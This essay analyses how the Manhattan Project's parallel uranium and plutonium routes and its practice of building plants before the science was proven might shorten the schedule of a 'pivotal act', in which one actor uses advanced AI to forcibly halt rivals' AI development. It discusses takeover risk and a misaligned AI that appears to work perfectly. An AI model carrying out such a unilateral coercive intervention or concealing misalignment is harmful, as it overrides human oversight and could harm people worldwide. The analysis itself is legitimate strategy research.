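# The Manhattan Project's parallel paths as a model for shortening a decisive AI intervention

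## What a decisive act is and why its schedule matters

A decisive act is an intervention in which one actor uses advanced AI to end its rivals' development of dangerous AI or delay it for a long time. Many writers on AI risk call this a "pivotal act". The actor, perhaps a company or a government, would have a more capable AI system than anyone else, but only for a limited time. Before its rivals caught up, it would have to make sure the system does what its developers intend, prepare the intervention, carry it out, and keep the rivals from starting again. If done one after another, these steps could take longer than the time available.

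The Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, faced a similar deadline because the US government feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Its managers pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, and they began building plants while scientists were still working out what the plants had to do. Could an AI project save time in the same way, and what would it risk?

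### The idea and the case for it

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His entry *Pivotal act* in the online encyclopedia Arbital defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict and excludes both curing cancer and raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces disastrous. Most inventions are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues after them. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal.

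That definition is too broad for a question about schedules, because Arbital counts some acts that don't affect rivals' projects, such as greatly enhancing human intelligence. It is also hard to plan around, since nobody can check an effect a billion years out. "Decisive act" covers only the part that a planner could schedule, which is stopping rivals' dangerous projects for a long time.

A decisive act is closely related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Bostrom coined the phrase in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage is a position, whereas a decisive act is something an actor does from a position. An actor can easily be wrong about whether it holds such an advantage. In an online discussion of the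 concept hosted by Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader offered the American bomb as an example, saying that the United States could perhaps have dominated the world with its first few weapons but did not try. Another reader doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

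*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known argument for attempting a decisive act. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Aligning one AGI does not make the others safe. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more actors will be able to. If the big developers all held back, they would only postpone the problem. Building something weak and harmless does not help either. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous system six months later.

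So somebody has to use a powerful system to do "some single very large thing". Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He offers it as a rough gauge of the power required and says it is not a proposal. He concludes that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform. If that is right, the project cannot avoid the alignment problem by choosing a modest intervention.

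The time figures here are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on the premise that nothing gentler would work. *AGI Ruin* is also very pessimistic about alignment, but the case for acting does not require that pessimism. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that the first AGIs will probably follow orders, and still expects the groups that control them to attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spreads, even at some risk.

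In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch objects to building an institution around a plan to forcibly shut down everyone else. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a different plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If they did, a single actor would lose most of its reason to move alone. The case for a decisive act therefore depends on coordination failing or coming too late.

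### Four steps and a deadline

A decisive act breaks down into four steps.

| Step | What it produces | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | An AI system that pursues what its developers intend, with evidence good enough to act on | For the final checks, the system that will actually do the work |
| Building | The tools, infrastructure and organisation for the intervention | A plan, and perhaps the AI system's own labour |
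| Execution | A halt to rivals' dangerous development | Alignment and building |
| Enforcement | A halt that lasts, through inspection, agreement or compulsion | Execution, though inspectors and rules can exist earlier |

Some of these dependencies are firmer than others. Execution depends very firmly on alignment, because the AI system does the executing. Enforcement depends more loosely on execution. It can't begin until execution succeeds, but a project that waited until then to plan it would be in trouble, because a rival who can replace lost hardware is set back only by the time it takes to rebuild.

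People can do some of the building without an aligned AI, such as hiring staff, securing computing power and settling who has authority over the project. But *AGI Ruin* assumes that the act requires abilities humans lack. If so, humans may be unable to design some of the tools, and the AI system would have to design them. A project that lets the system do this before anyone has established its alignment is already relying on it. This may be the riskiest thing the project does, even though it looks like harmless preparation on a chart.

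The deadline is the leader's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leading project's current capability. Yudkowsky mentions leads of six months to three years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans partly by how much lead they assume. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work, while in Plan C a leading company has only two to nine months. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements, but they show that people now use "lead" to mean time the leader can spend. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* likewise describes a scenario in which a responsible company leads and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

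Whether the four steps fit inside the lead depends on the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. The critical path determines the earliest possible completion date, so speeding up work off that path does not bring the date forward.

As an invented example, suppose alignment takes 12 months, building 8, execution 1, and setting up enforcement 6. Done in sequence, these steps take 27 months, which fits only the upper end of Greenblatt's Plan B. If the project can do all the building and all the preparation for enforcement during alignment, the critical path is alignment followed by execution, or 13 months. That is less than half the original time, and the two steps that matter most for safety still happen in the same order.

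It still does not fit Plan C. Hiring more engineers to build would not help, since building already has four months to spare. With a lead of nine months, the project has to do the alignment work faster, lengthen the lead, or begin execution before alignment is finished. The first few overlaps between stages add little risk, but the dangerous one is also the one that would most tempt a project with a short lead.

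The lead begins to run down once the leader has the capability that rivals are chasing, so any work the project finishes before then uses up none of it. Plans, staff and agreements can probably be in place by that point, but final tests on the system itself have to wait until it exists.

### Two practices that both get called parallel

"Doing things in parallel" can mean two quite different things, and the Manhattan Project did both.

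Taking parallel paths can mean pursuing two or more ways to the same result at once, where one success is enough. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, takes this definition from the management researchers Abernathy and Rosenbloom, who contrasted it with committing to the most promising approach and turning to others only if it fails. Parallel paths make sense when nobody can tell in advance which path will work or be quickest. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, warned that discarding some of the methods of separating uranium might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

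It can also mean starting a later step before the step it depends on is finished, which defence officials call concurrency. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had used concurrency before, but according to Lenfle the project was the first to extend it to fundamental research. Groves wrote afterwards that people on the project always assumed success long before they had any real basis for doing so, because no other way could "telescope the time required".

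An atomic bomb runs on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The project had two routes to take because its scientists knew of two materials that could sustain such a reaction.

- **Uranium-235** occurs in nature but makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. That takes enormous plants.
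- **Plutonium** comes from nuclear reactors, which turn some of the uranium-238 into the new element. Because it is a different element, chemists can extract it by chemical means, which is much easier. But in 1942 almost nobody knew anything about how it behaved.

The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium because either would work in a bomb. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood but hard to obtain, while plutonium was easier to obtain but barely understood.

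Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, draws the bomb's prerequisites as a diagram of "and" and "or" relations, which helps distinguish the two practices. Bomb development needed either a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb. The plutonium bomb needed the idea, the plutonium and a working implosion design, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal inward. Parallel routes belong where the diagram has an "or". Items joined by an "and" are all required, so the only question is how early each can start. Ord points out that the diagram does not show sequence. For example, every country in the race began designing reactors before it had the idea of a plutonium bomb.

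A decisive act succeeds only if all four of its steps succeed. Alignment and enforcement are both required, so alignment is not a backup for enforcement in the way that plutonium was a backup for uranium. The Manhattan Project's decision to pursue both materials therefore supports running several alignment methods in parallel, but it doesn't directly support running alignment and execution in parallel. The relevant precedent for that is Groves's decision to start building before the science was proven.

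The two practices also go wrong in different ways. Parallel routes cost money and take up scarce experts' time, and they can still fail together if one hidden fault defeats them all, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if two alignment methods rely on the same misleading test, the second adds no protection against that test's errors.

When steps overlap, an early assumption may turn out to be wrong, and the later work then has to be redone. The US Congressional Budget Office examined this risk in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), which compared the degree of overlap in 14 major weapons programmes with their cost growth and delays. Such rework is expensive but survivable, whereas a project that began execution with a system it wrongly believed to be aligned might get no chance to redo anything. This is why *AGI Ruin* emphasises the "first critical try".

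### Which parts of the comparison others have made

People often talk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", but usually not in reference to scheduling. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the name for a national race to superintelligence, and argue that the assumptions that make such a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research group Forethought uses the comparison to discuss merging Western development into a single project, which it tentatively thinks would be bad because it would concentrate power.

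Two shorter pieces address the question of time more directly. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, wants more alignment agendas running at once, partly because the existing teams may not have enough serial time, and partly so that the agendas do not all fail for the same reason. This applies the parallel-routes half of the comparison to one of the four steps. Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagines a crash programme with a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and doubts that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve alignment in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide up. One commenter on the post described plutonium as a gamble to speed up a project that would eventually have succeeded with uranium alone. The commenter also thought the theory of the bomb in 1942 was considerably more advanced than the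 theory of aligned AGI in 2022, and van Merwijk agreed.

Ord's treatment of the bomb as a reference case for AI is the fullest, covering prerequisites, costs, secrecy, spying and the scientists' attempts to control what they had made. It does not set out a schedule for stopping rival AI projects, and no published work seems to have tested such a schedule against both wartime practices. Ord treats the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. He warns against relying on it too heavily, because the world is not on the brink of total war and the new technologies are not themselves weapons.

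## Wartime evidence on making uranium and plutonium at the same time

Conant's warning about the slower horse comes from a letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office. Conant, a chemist who supervised the American bomb research, discussed five ways of making bomb material that all looked about equally promising. They were unlikely to take equally long, though, because unforeseen delays might put one method six months or a year behind another, and nobody could tell which methods would be delayed.

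Lenfle quotes this letter under two dates, 14 May and 14 April, and treats all five methods as ways of separating uranium. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, released just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, dates it to 14 May and lists three methods for uranium and two for plutonium. Henry Smyth was a physicist on the committee overseeing the work at the time, so his version is probably right. The difference matters because five uranium methods would have protected the project only against engineering trouble, while working on two materials also gave it some protection against a surprise in the physics. As late as December 1942, Bush warned the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that plutonium might not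 explode.

Nine days after the letter, Conant met the leaders of the various research programmes. Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb*, an excerpt from a biography of Conant, that they predicted six bombs might be ready by July 1944 but could not agree on the best way to make them. Conant recommended continuing with everything, more out of despair at this disagreement than out of enthusiasm. His main reason was fear of Germany, because he thought even three months' delay might be fatal. But he also admitted to Bush that scientists whose methods lost out might complain to the country's leading physicists, so pursuing every method was partly a way to avoid conflict among the scientists.

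Conant estimated that taking all the methods to production would cost $500 million. Smyth recounts that Conant thought the right amount to spend depended on whether atomic bombs would decide the war or merely add to other weapons. If they would decide it, he saw almost no limit on spending. In a 1965 conversation, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *James B. Conant's Interview*, he said the committee had recommended an all-out effort only if the urgency justified one, and that only the president could judge that. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June 1942.

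Groves, who took charge of the project that September, turned Conant's argument into a rule. If one method was good and another was promising, the project should build plants for both, because construction was slow and time mattered more than money. In October Groves gave the reactor designers in Chicago a week to settle on a design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none.

Groves could get money more easily than workers and materials. When asked in 1965, Conant remembered little about the meetings of 1942, but he did remember the struggle over priority for workers and materials, and he thought nobody could have built the plants without that priority. Bush and Conant had warned in June 1942 that a fast programme would interfere with other war work. Parallel routes were possible because the government let the project take scarce people and materials from everyone else.

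### How the routes worked

All the uranium methods used the difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238, which is just over 1%. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's history, describes how each one worked.

**The centrifuge** was the early favourite and received much of the first funding. It rapidly spins uranium in gas form inside a cylinder, so that the heavier molecules move outwards and operators can draw off the lighter ones near the centre. Each machine separates very little, so a plant would have needed tens of thousands. The engineering company Westinghouse could not stop its model from vibrating and breaking parts, and the project's governing committee cancelled the work in November 1942. Hershberg reports that the centrifuge's supporters repeatedly tried to revive it.

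**The electromagnetic method** sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply. Separate containers catch the two resulting streams. In 1940, a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, converted a particle accelerator into a much stronger version of the instrument, which became the model for the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant's separation tanks and magnets stood in large ovals called racetracks.

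Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often. Each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a percent, so the gas has to go through thousands of stages. The design for K-25, the plant planned at Oak Ridge, had 4,600. Its barrier needed millions of holes per square inch and had to resist a very corrosive gas, and for a long time nobody could make one that worked.

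**Thermal diffusion**, which was not on Conant's list, enriches uranium by putting liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules gather near the hot wall, and convection carries them to the top. The method is simple, but on its own it could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. Philip Abelson developed it for the US Navy after the government's uranium committee decided in 1940 that it was not worth pursuing. The S-50 plant later used the method.

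The project made plutonium in reactors, which it called piles. Each needed a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons so that they were more likely to split another atom. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new splits each split causes. If *k* falls below 1, the reaction dies out. Cooling pipes and control equipment absorb neutrons and lower *k*, so a working experimental reactor did not guarantee that a factory-scale one would work.

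Conant had counted graphite and heavy-water reactors as separate methods, but by June the planners counted them as one, making four methods in all. Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work, went ahead with graphite because the only heavy water available was a small stock that the British had smuggled out of France. The project still built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed.

The plutonium made in the reactor had to be extracted in a chemical plant. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had identified plutonium, worked on four extraction methods with engineers from the chemical company DuPont. The chosen method would have to work at about a billion times its laboratory scale. By May 1943 two methods remained, and even Seaborg saw little difference between them. DuPont chose the less corrosive one, with Seaborg's guarantee that it would recover at least half of the plutonium.

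### What the planners expected to spend

In the report of December 1942, Bush estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million. The table compares that estimate with what the project had spent by the end of 1945.

| Route | Planned cost | Share of plan | Actual cost by end of 1945 | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | 38% | about $512 million | 27% |
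| Plutonium reactors (mainly Hanford) | $100 million | 25% | about $390 million | 21% |
| Heavy water | $20 million | 5% | about $27 million | 1% |
| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | $10 million | 2.5% | about $478 million | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | none | 0% | about $16 million | under 1% |

The rest went to raw materials, research, the bomb laboratory, housing and other shared costs. Total spending by that date was about $1.9 billion. Gosling gives a higher figure of $2.2 billion for the plants, towns and research together.

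The planners were badly wrong about the electromagnetic method. A committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed all the routes in November 1942 and thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance. It calculated that an electromagnetic plant would need at least 22,000 separation units to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and recommended only a small plant of 110 units to supply physicists with samples. Conant objected that a diffusion plant would produce nothing useful until it was complete, whereas each electromagnetic racetrack could start work as soon as it was ready. The two sides compromised on about 500 units, and Groves later doubled the size of the complex.

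Conant was right about this. The method allotted 2.5% of the planned budget carried out the final stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, while the committee's favourite did not begin production until January 1945. If Groves had divided the money in proportion to the experts' confidence, the uranium bomb would probably have been late.

Plutonium was a second material with its own physics and factories, yet it took only about a fifth of the project's spending. Most of the cost of pursuing several methods at once came from running two enormous uranium plants side by side.

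### Building plants before the science was ready

Groves also overlapped steps within each route. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to build full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the reactors without waiting for results from pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in an experimental reactor in Chicago.

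The designers did not know how much material the plants had to make. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the amount needed for a bomb was, expecting them to say within 25% or 50%. They said it was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared this to asking a caterer to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. By December the estimates had more than doubled since June, and in July 1943 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates. This uncertainty affected every route, so having several gave no protection against it, and Groves could only respond by building bigger plants.

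Y-12 provides the clearest record of the problems caused by skipping the pilot plant. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first racetrack be running by 1 July. Engineers fixed the main design in March while Lawrence's laboratory was still improving the equipment, and builders started on the second-stage plant before anyone had formally authorised it. When operators began testing the first racetrack that autumn, tanks leaked and moved out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack, which started in January 1944, was not much better. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late.

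The four-month delay shows that engineers had to make up for much of the testing they had skipped by repairing a full-sized factory later. A pilot plant might have revealed the same faults earlier and more cheaply, but it would have taken time to build and run, so the delay doesn't measure the overall effect of the overlap.

K-25 was a bigger gamble. Work on its half-mile-long main building began in September 1943, when nobody had a usable barrier, and the building had little purpose without one. Because Groves built it anyway, K-25 could begin operating as soon as the barrier was ready rather than a year or more later. If the barrier had never worked, the project would have lost most of the money. It could have survived that loss because it had other routes, which made building early much safer. A project with only one route would have had far more reason to wait for the barrier.

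DuPont developed the pilot plant and the factory for plutonium almost at the same time. It broke ground for X-10, a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, in February 1943. X-10 used air for cooling, partly because the engineers expected the full-scale reactors to use helium, another gas. Late that month, DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt reluctantly chose water for the full-scale reactors. X-10 still provided plutonium samples and practice in handling the material, but its design was now rather different from that of the full-scale reactors.

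The big reactors went up at Hanford in Washington State, far from any large town. Greenewalt worried that their design left a margin of only about 1% in *k*. The Chicago physicists' plan needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium, but DuPont's engineers added some 500 more, which many of the physicists thought was a waste of time.

The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944, ran for some hours, and then gradually lost power until the reaction stopped. Later it started again by itself and repeated the cycle. The physicists worked out that the reactor was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well, which pushed *k* below 1. As the xenon decayed, *k* recovered. X-10 had run at much too low a power to make the problem obvious. DuPont loaded uranium into the extra tubes, which raised *k* enough to overcome the xenon. Without those tubes, engineers would probably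 have had to rebuild the reactor's core.

Engineers solved this problem by using a general margin they had added without knowing what it would be for. Neither a second route nor the pilot plant solved it. Such margins belong in any overlapping schedule, since the builders are working from assumptions that nobody has checked. For an AI project, they might mean spare time and computing power for alignment work, or more inspection capacity than the plan seems to need.

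But all these faults were easy to notice. When a racetrack short-circuited or a reactor lost power, the operators had time to find out why. Groves could build on unproven science because the plants mostly failed in obvious ways, before anyone relied on their product. A misaligned AI system might instead appear to work perfectly. The wartime record is therefore much better evidence for overlapping construction than for acting on an unverified system.

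### How competitors became stages of one process

By the spring of 1944, two years of parallel work had produced no route that was clearly going to succeed. The uranium programme was in serious trouble. Y-12 had made about 200 grams of material by the end of February, but it was only 12% uranium-235. K-25 still lacked a good barrier. Even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, gave up on it and urged Groves to expand Y-12. Plutonium would soon face a separate crisis, when the simpler bomb design proved unsuitable for it.

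It helped to use the uranium methods in sequence instead of treating them as alternatives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that Abelson's thermal diffusion process could slightly enrich uranium to feed Y-12. (Gosling dates the suggestion to late April 1944 and Lenfle to June.) An electromagnetic tank can process only so much uranium in a day, so the uranium-235 it collects rises roughly in proportion to the concentration of its feed. Feed at 1.4% instead of the natural 0.7% would about double the output without adding tanks.

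Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, with 2,142 columns, about 21 copies of Abelson's 100-column plant, and gave the contractor 90 days from 27 September 1944. It used steam from K-25's nearly complete power station. K-25 started in January 1945 and S-50 began production early that year. Both initially fed Y-12 directly. In February a committee at Oak Ridge concluded that it was best for S-50 to feed K-25 and for K-25 to feed Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed it. This arrangement let each plant do only the part of the enrichment that suited it.

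S-50 was nearly never built. The government's uranium committee rejected the method in 1940, the British dismissed it in 1941, and Bush and Conant thought in 1942 that it would take too long. It survived because the Navy kept paying Abelson for work on submarine power. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves was out of touch with the Navy's research when Oppenheimer wrote to him. So the Manhattan Project's carefully planned parallel programme left out a useful route that the Navy happened to be funding.

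S-50's contribution is less clear. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that the plant sped up production of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by only about a week. Lenfle thinks that feeding Y-12 from the other plants "very probably saved the uranium path". Both claims can be true, since Lenfle is also counting K-25, which could enrich uranium much further. Even so, the rescue looks less dramatic if S-50, the part that managers improvised in 1944, saved only about a week.

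Lenfle concludes more broadly that parallel routes are valuable partly because they give managers more ways to respond to surprises. Earlier writers on parallel projects, starting with the economist Richard Nelson in 1959, mostly imagined managers who begin with several options and choose one as their estimates improve. But Groves and Oppenheimer also combined the uranium methods and added thermal diffusion, which planners had previously rejected, and they switched people at Los Alamos from one bomb design to another.

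This seems right, although Lenfle's chronology is too neat. Lenfle describes pure competition until mid-1944, then a crisis, then combination. Gosling's account puts the change much earlier. In March 1943 Y-12 already had a two-stage design, in which the first set of racetracks fed the second. In late summer 1943 the managers cut the most troublesome part of K-25 and decided to use the rest to produce roughly half-enriched material for Y-12 to finish. Groves had been moving from competition to combination for almost a year before the crisis, so the lesson is more about reviewing the routes regularly than about improvising under pressure.

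The December 1942 report supports this reading. Bush explained that in June the planners had hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months. When the time came, they could drop only the centrifuge, and Bush did not think it safe to drop more. The review had a set date and a real chance of cancelling methods, but the evidence was too weak to show which method was best.

Lenfle points out that the uranium plants could be combined because they all made uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so one plant's product could be another's raw material. Uranium and plutonium production could not be combined this way, and the project had to carry both through to the end. Combining the plants also required someone with an overview of the whole project, which secrecy allowed few people to have. Conant recalled that he and Richard Tolman were the only scientific advisers who could visit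 all the sites.

Alignment methods may or may not meet the technical condition. If one method makes a model's reasoning easier to read, a second method that monitors the reasoning gets better input, much as Y-12 did. Two training methods that require incompatible changes to the same model are more like the uranium and plutonium paths. A project would have to run them on separate models and pay for both.

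### The comparison with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the whole schedule. In December 1942 Bush thought that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though he admitted this was close to pure speculation. The evidence was that German scientists had started in 1939 and that Germany was taking heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway.

According to Gosling, Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies found this out only in 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission called ALSOS reached Europe. By then the Americans had built most of their plants. They had skipped the pilot plants to win a race in which they had a large and growing lead.

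Germany is an imperfect comparison for judging the value of parallel routes, but its reactor program did rely on the slower option. German physicists chose heavy water to moderate their reactors because a misleading measurement had led them to conclude that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Their supply depended on the Norwegian plant, which saboteurs and bombers attacked. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans used graphite and kept heavy water as a backup.

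But the two programmes differed in too many other ways. German scientists also worked on separating uranium, including with centrifuges, but they tried their methods only in small laboratories. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort on the American scale, and the war was wearing down the economy that would have had to support one. Germany built nothing like Oak Ridge or Hanford, so its experience is weak evidence on whether factories should follow one method or several.

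With hindsight, the Americans could almost certainly have built a bomb using plutonium alone. The test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 used plutonium from reactors and did not depend on the uranium plants K-25, Y-12 and S-50. Those plants had also competed with Hanford for engineers and materials, so a plutonium-only project might have finished sooner. Concentrating on plutonium would have reduced the work Germany had to do, but not enough for it to build a bomb. It would still have needed a working reactor, then production reactors, a chemical plant for a new element and a difficult type of bomb. When the war ended, it did not yet have a working reactor.

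However, judging the American choice by hindsight is misleading. In the summer of 1944, the project's leaders knew that the simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium, and they did not know whether the harder one would. If they had cancelled the uranium work in 1942, they would have had no alternative if the harder design failed.

### How much time the two practices saved

Lenfle thinks a more orderly approach, with the basic research finished first, would have delayed the bomb by years. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the project with a different plan. Some rough limits on the delay are still possible.

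Making uranium and plutonium in parallel saved little time on the first weapon. The United States tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. If the project had lost either material and everything else had gone the same way, its first usable bomb would have come within about three weeks of the actual date. The main benefit was insurance against one route failing, and the value of that insurance depends on how likely failure looked beforehand.

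Overlapping the steps appears to have saved much more than the three weeks. Groves authorised Hanford around the start of 1943, and its first reactor started up about 20 months later. X-10's plutonium reached Los Alamos in April 1944. If Groves had waited for that result before beginning Hanford, and the work had still taken 20 months, the reactor would have started up in December 1945, about 15 months later than it did and after the war had ended. This estimate is crude, because engineers with better knowledge might have built Hanford faster, or used the waiting time to finish the design.

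Pursuing several methods at once mostly improved the Manhattan Project's chance of success, while the project shortened its schedule by starting work before the knowledge it depended on was secure. This is awkward for a decisive AI intervention, because the equivalent of the first practice, running several alignment methods at once, is the safer of the two.

Competent people also seriously considered relying on a single route. In 1941 the British MAUD committee, whose report persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible, recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed every other route. In 1942 the American executive committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method until Conant talked its members out of it. On the actual timetable, the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, would have missed the summer of 1945 on its own, and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, would have lacked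 the enriched feed that raised its output. These comparisons are unfair to both plans, since a single route would have received more people and money. But the committees' preferences show that good scientists with the best evidence available favored different routes.

The project's forecasts suggest that the uncertainty fell more on cost than on schedule. In December 1942 Bush saw a good chance that regular production of bombs would begin by the middle of 1945. The test came two weeks after that, which is close for a technology that barely existed when he made the forecast. The cost, meanwhile, rose from $400 million to around $2 billion. Groves mostly responded to technical surprises by spending more instead of accepting delays. An AI project could do the same with computing power and staff, but only where more of them would help. The Manhattan Project could buy another racetrack, but more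 spending may not show whether an AI system is aligned.

Finally, people study the Manhattan Project because it worked. Some of its gambles came close to failing, and if the barrier had stayed useless or Hanford had had no spare tubes, people would now cite the project as a warning against building too early. One success shows that this approach can produce a result on a very tight schedule, but not how often it would.

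## Wartime evidence on bomb design, delivery and post-war control

Besides producing uranium and plutonium, the project had to design a bomb, prepare crews to drop it, and find some way to stop other countries from building their own. The Americans began designing the bomb and preparing crews long before they had enough material for one, but they left most of the work on post-war control until after the war.

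### Gun and implosion

The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943. According to its official record, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the design had to be ready by the time the factories had made enough material for a bomb. The designers therefore spent their first year planning a plutonium bomb with almost no plutonium to study.

A lump of uranium-235 or plutonium above a certain size, called the critical mass, can sustain a growing chain reaction. A bomb has to keep its material below that point until firing and then bring it together very fast. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the material blows itself apart with little effect, a failure the scientists called a fizzle.

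Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs. In the gun method, a charge fires one piece of fissile material down a barrel into another. In the implosion method, explosives surround a ball of the material and squeeze it until it is dense enough to react. The gun drew on long experience with artillery, but nobody had done anything like implosion, which needed an almost perfectly even squeeze. Early photographs showed jets of metal racing ahead of the rest, and some scientists wondered whether the jets were optical illusions.

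Most of the effort went into a gun-type plutonium bomb, because it was harder to design than a uranium one and a gun that worked for plutonium would also have worked for uranium. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion as a backup. An even smaller effort went into the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

### The spontaneous-fission crisis

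Plutonium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and release neutrons when they do. The more often this happens, the faster the gun has to be. The physicist Emilio Segrè measured the rate in tiny samples made with a particle accelerator. His measurements suggested that a gun would be just fast enough if it fired at about 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit of ordinary gun design.

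In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the X-10 reactor. Lenfle reports that it fissioned spontaneously five times as often as the earlier samples made in accelerators. Seaborg had warned that this might happen. Plutonium-239 that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and turn into plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously far more often. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240, because it is the same element. The physicists kept measuring until July and got the same result, and on 17 July the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun.

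Segrè's earlier measurements were sound, but they were of a slightly different material from the one Hanford would make. Los Alamos physicists caught the problem because they repeated the measurement as soon as they had the real product. An AI project could miss a similar problem if it tested an early model and assumed that a later one, trained differently, would behave the same way.

By then the overlap had wasted a good deal of work. Two plutonium guns had arrived in March and passed their field tests. The gun needed extremely pure plutonium, because light-element impurities also give off neutrons. The chemists had almost reached that standard, but implosion made it largely unnecessary. At Hanford the first reactor was almost complete and the second was half built, and nobody had a bomb that could use the plutonium they would make.

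Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in about two weeks. A new division under the physicist Robert Bacher designed the implosion bomb, and another under the chemist George Kistiakowsky worked on the explosives. Lenfle attributes this speed partly to the earlier decision to keep implosion going as a backup.

But a small backup group would probably not have been enough, and by July 1944 implosion was no longer a small effort. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested compressing the plutonium much faster, which would require less of it and tolerate more impurities. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to push the method hard. Hawkins and colleagues judge that its actual priority rose only slowly after that, because the engineers and workshops were organised around the gun. Even so, implosion had caught up with the gun in priority by the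 end of the year, and by April its facilities were much larger. The laboratory could switch quickly in July because its managers had spent nine months building up implosion, for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

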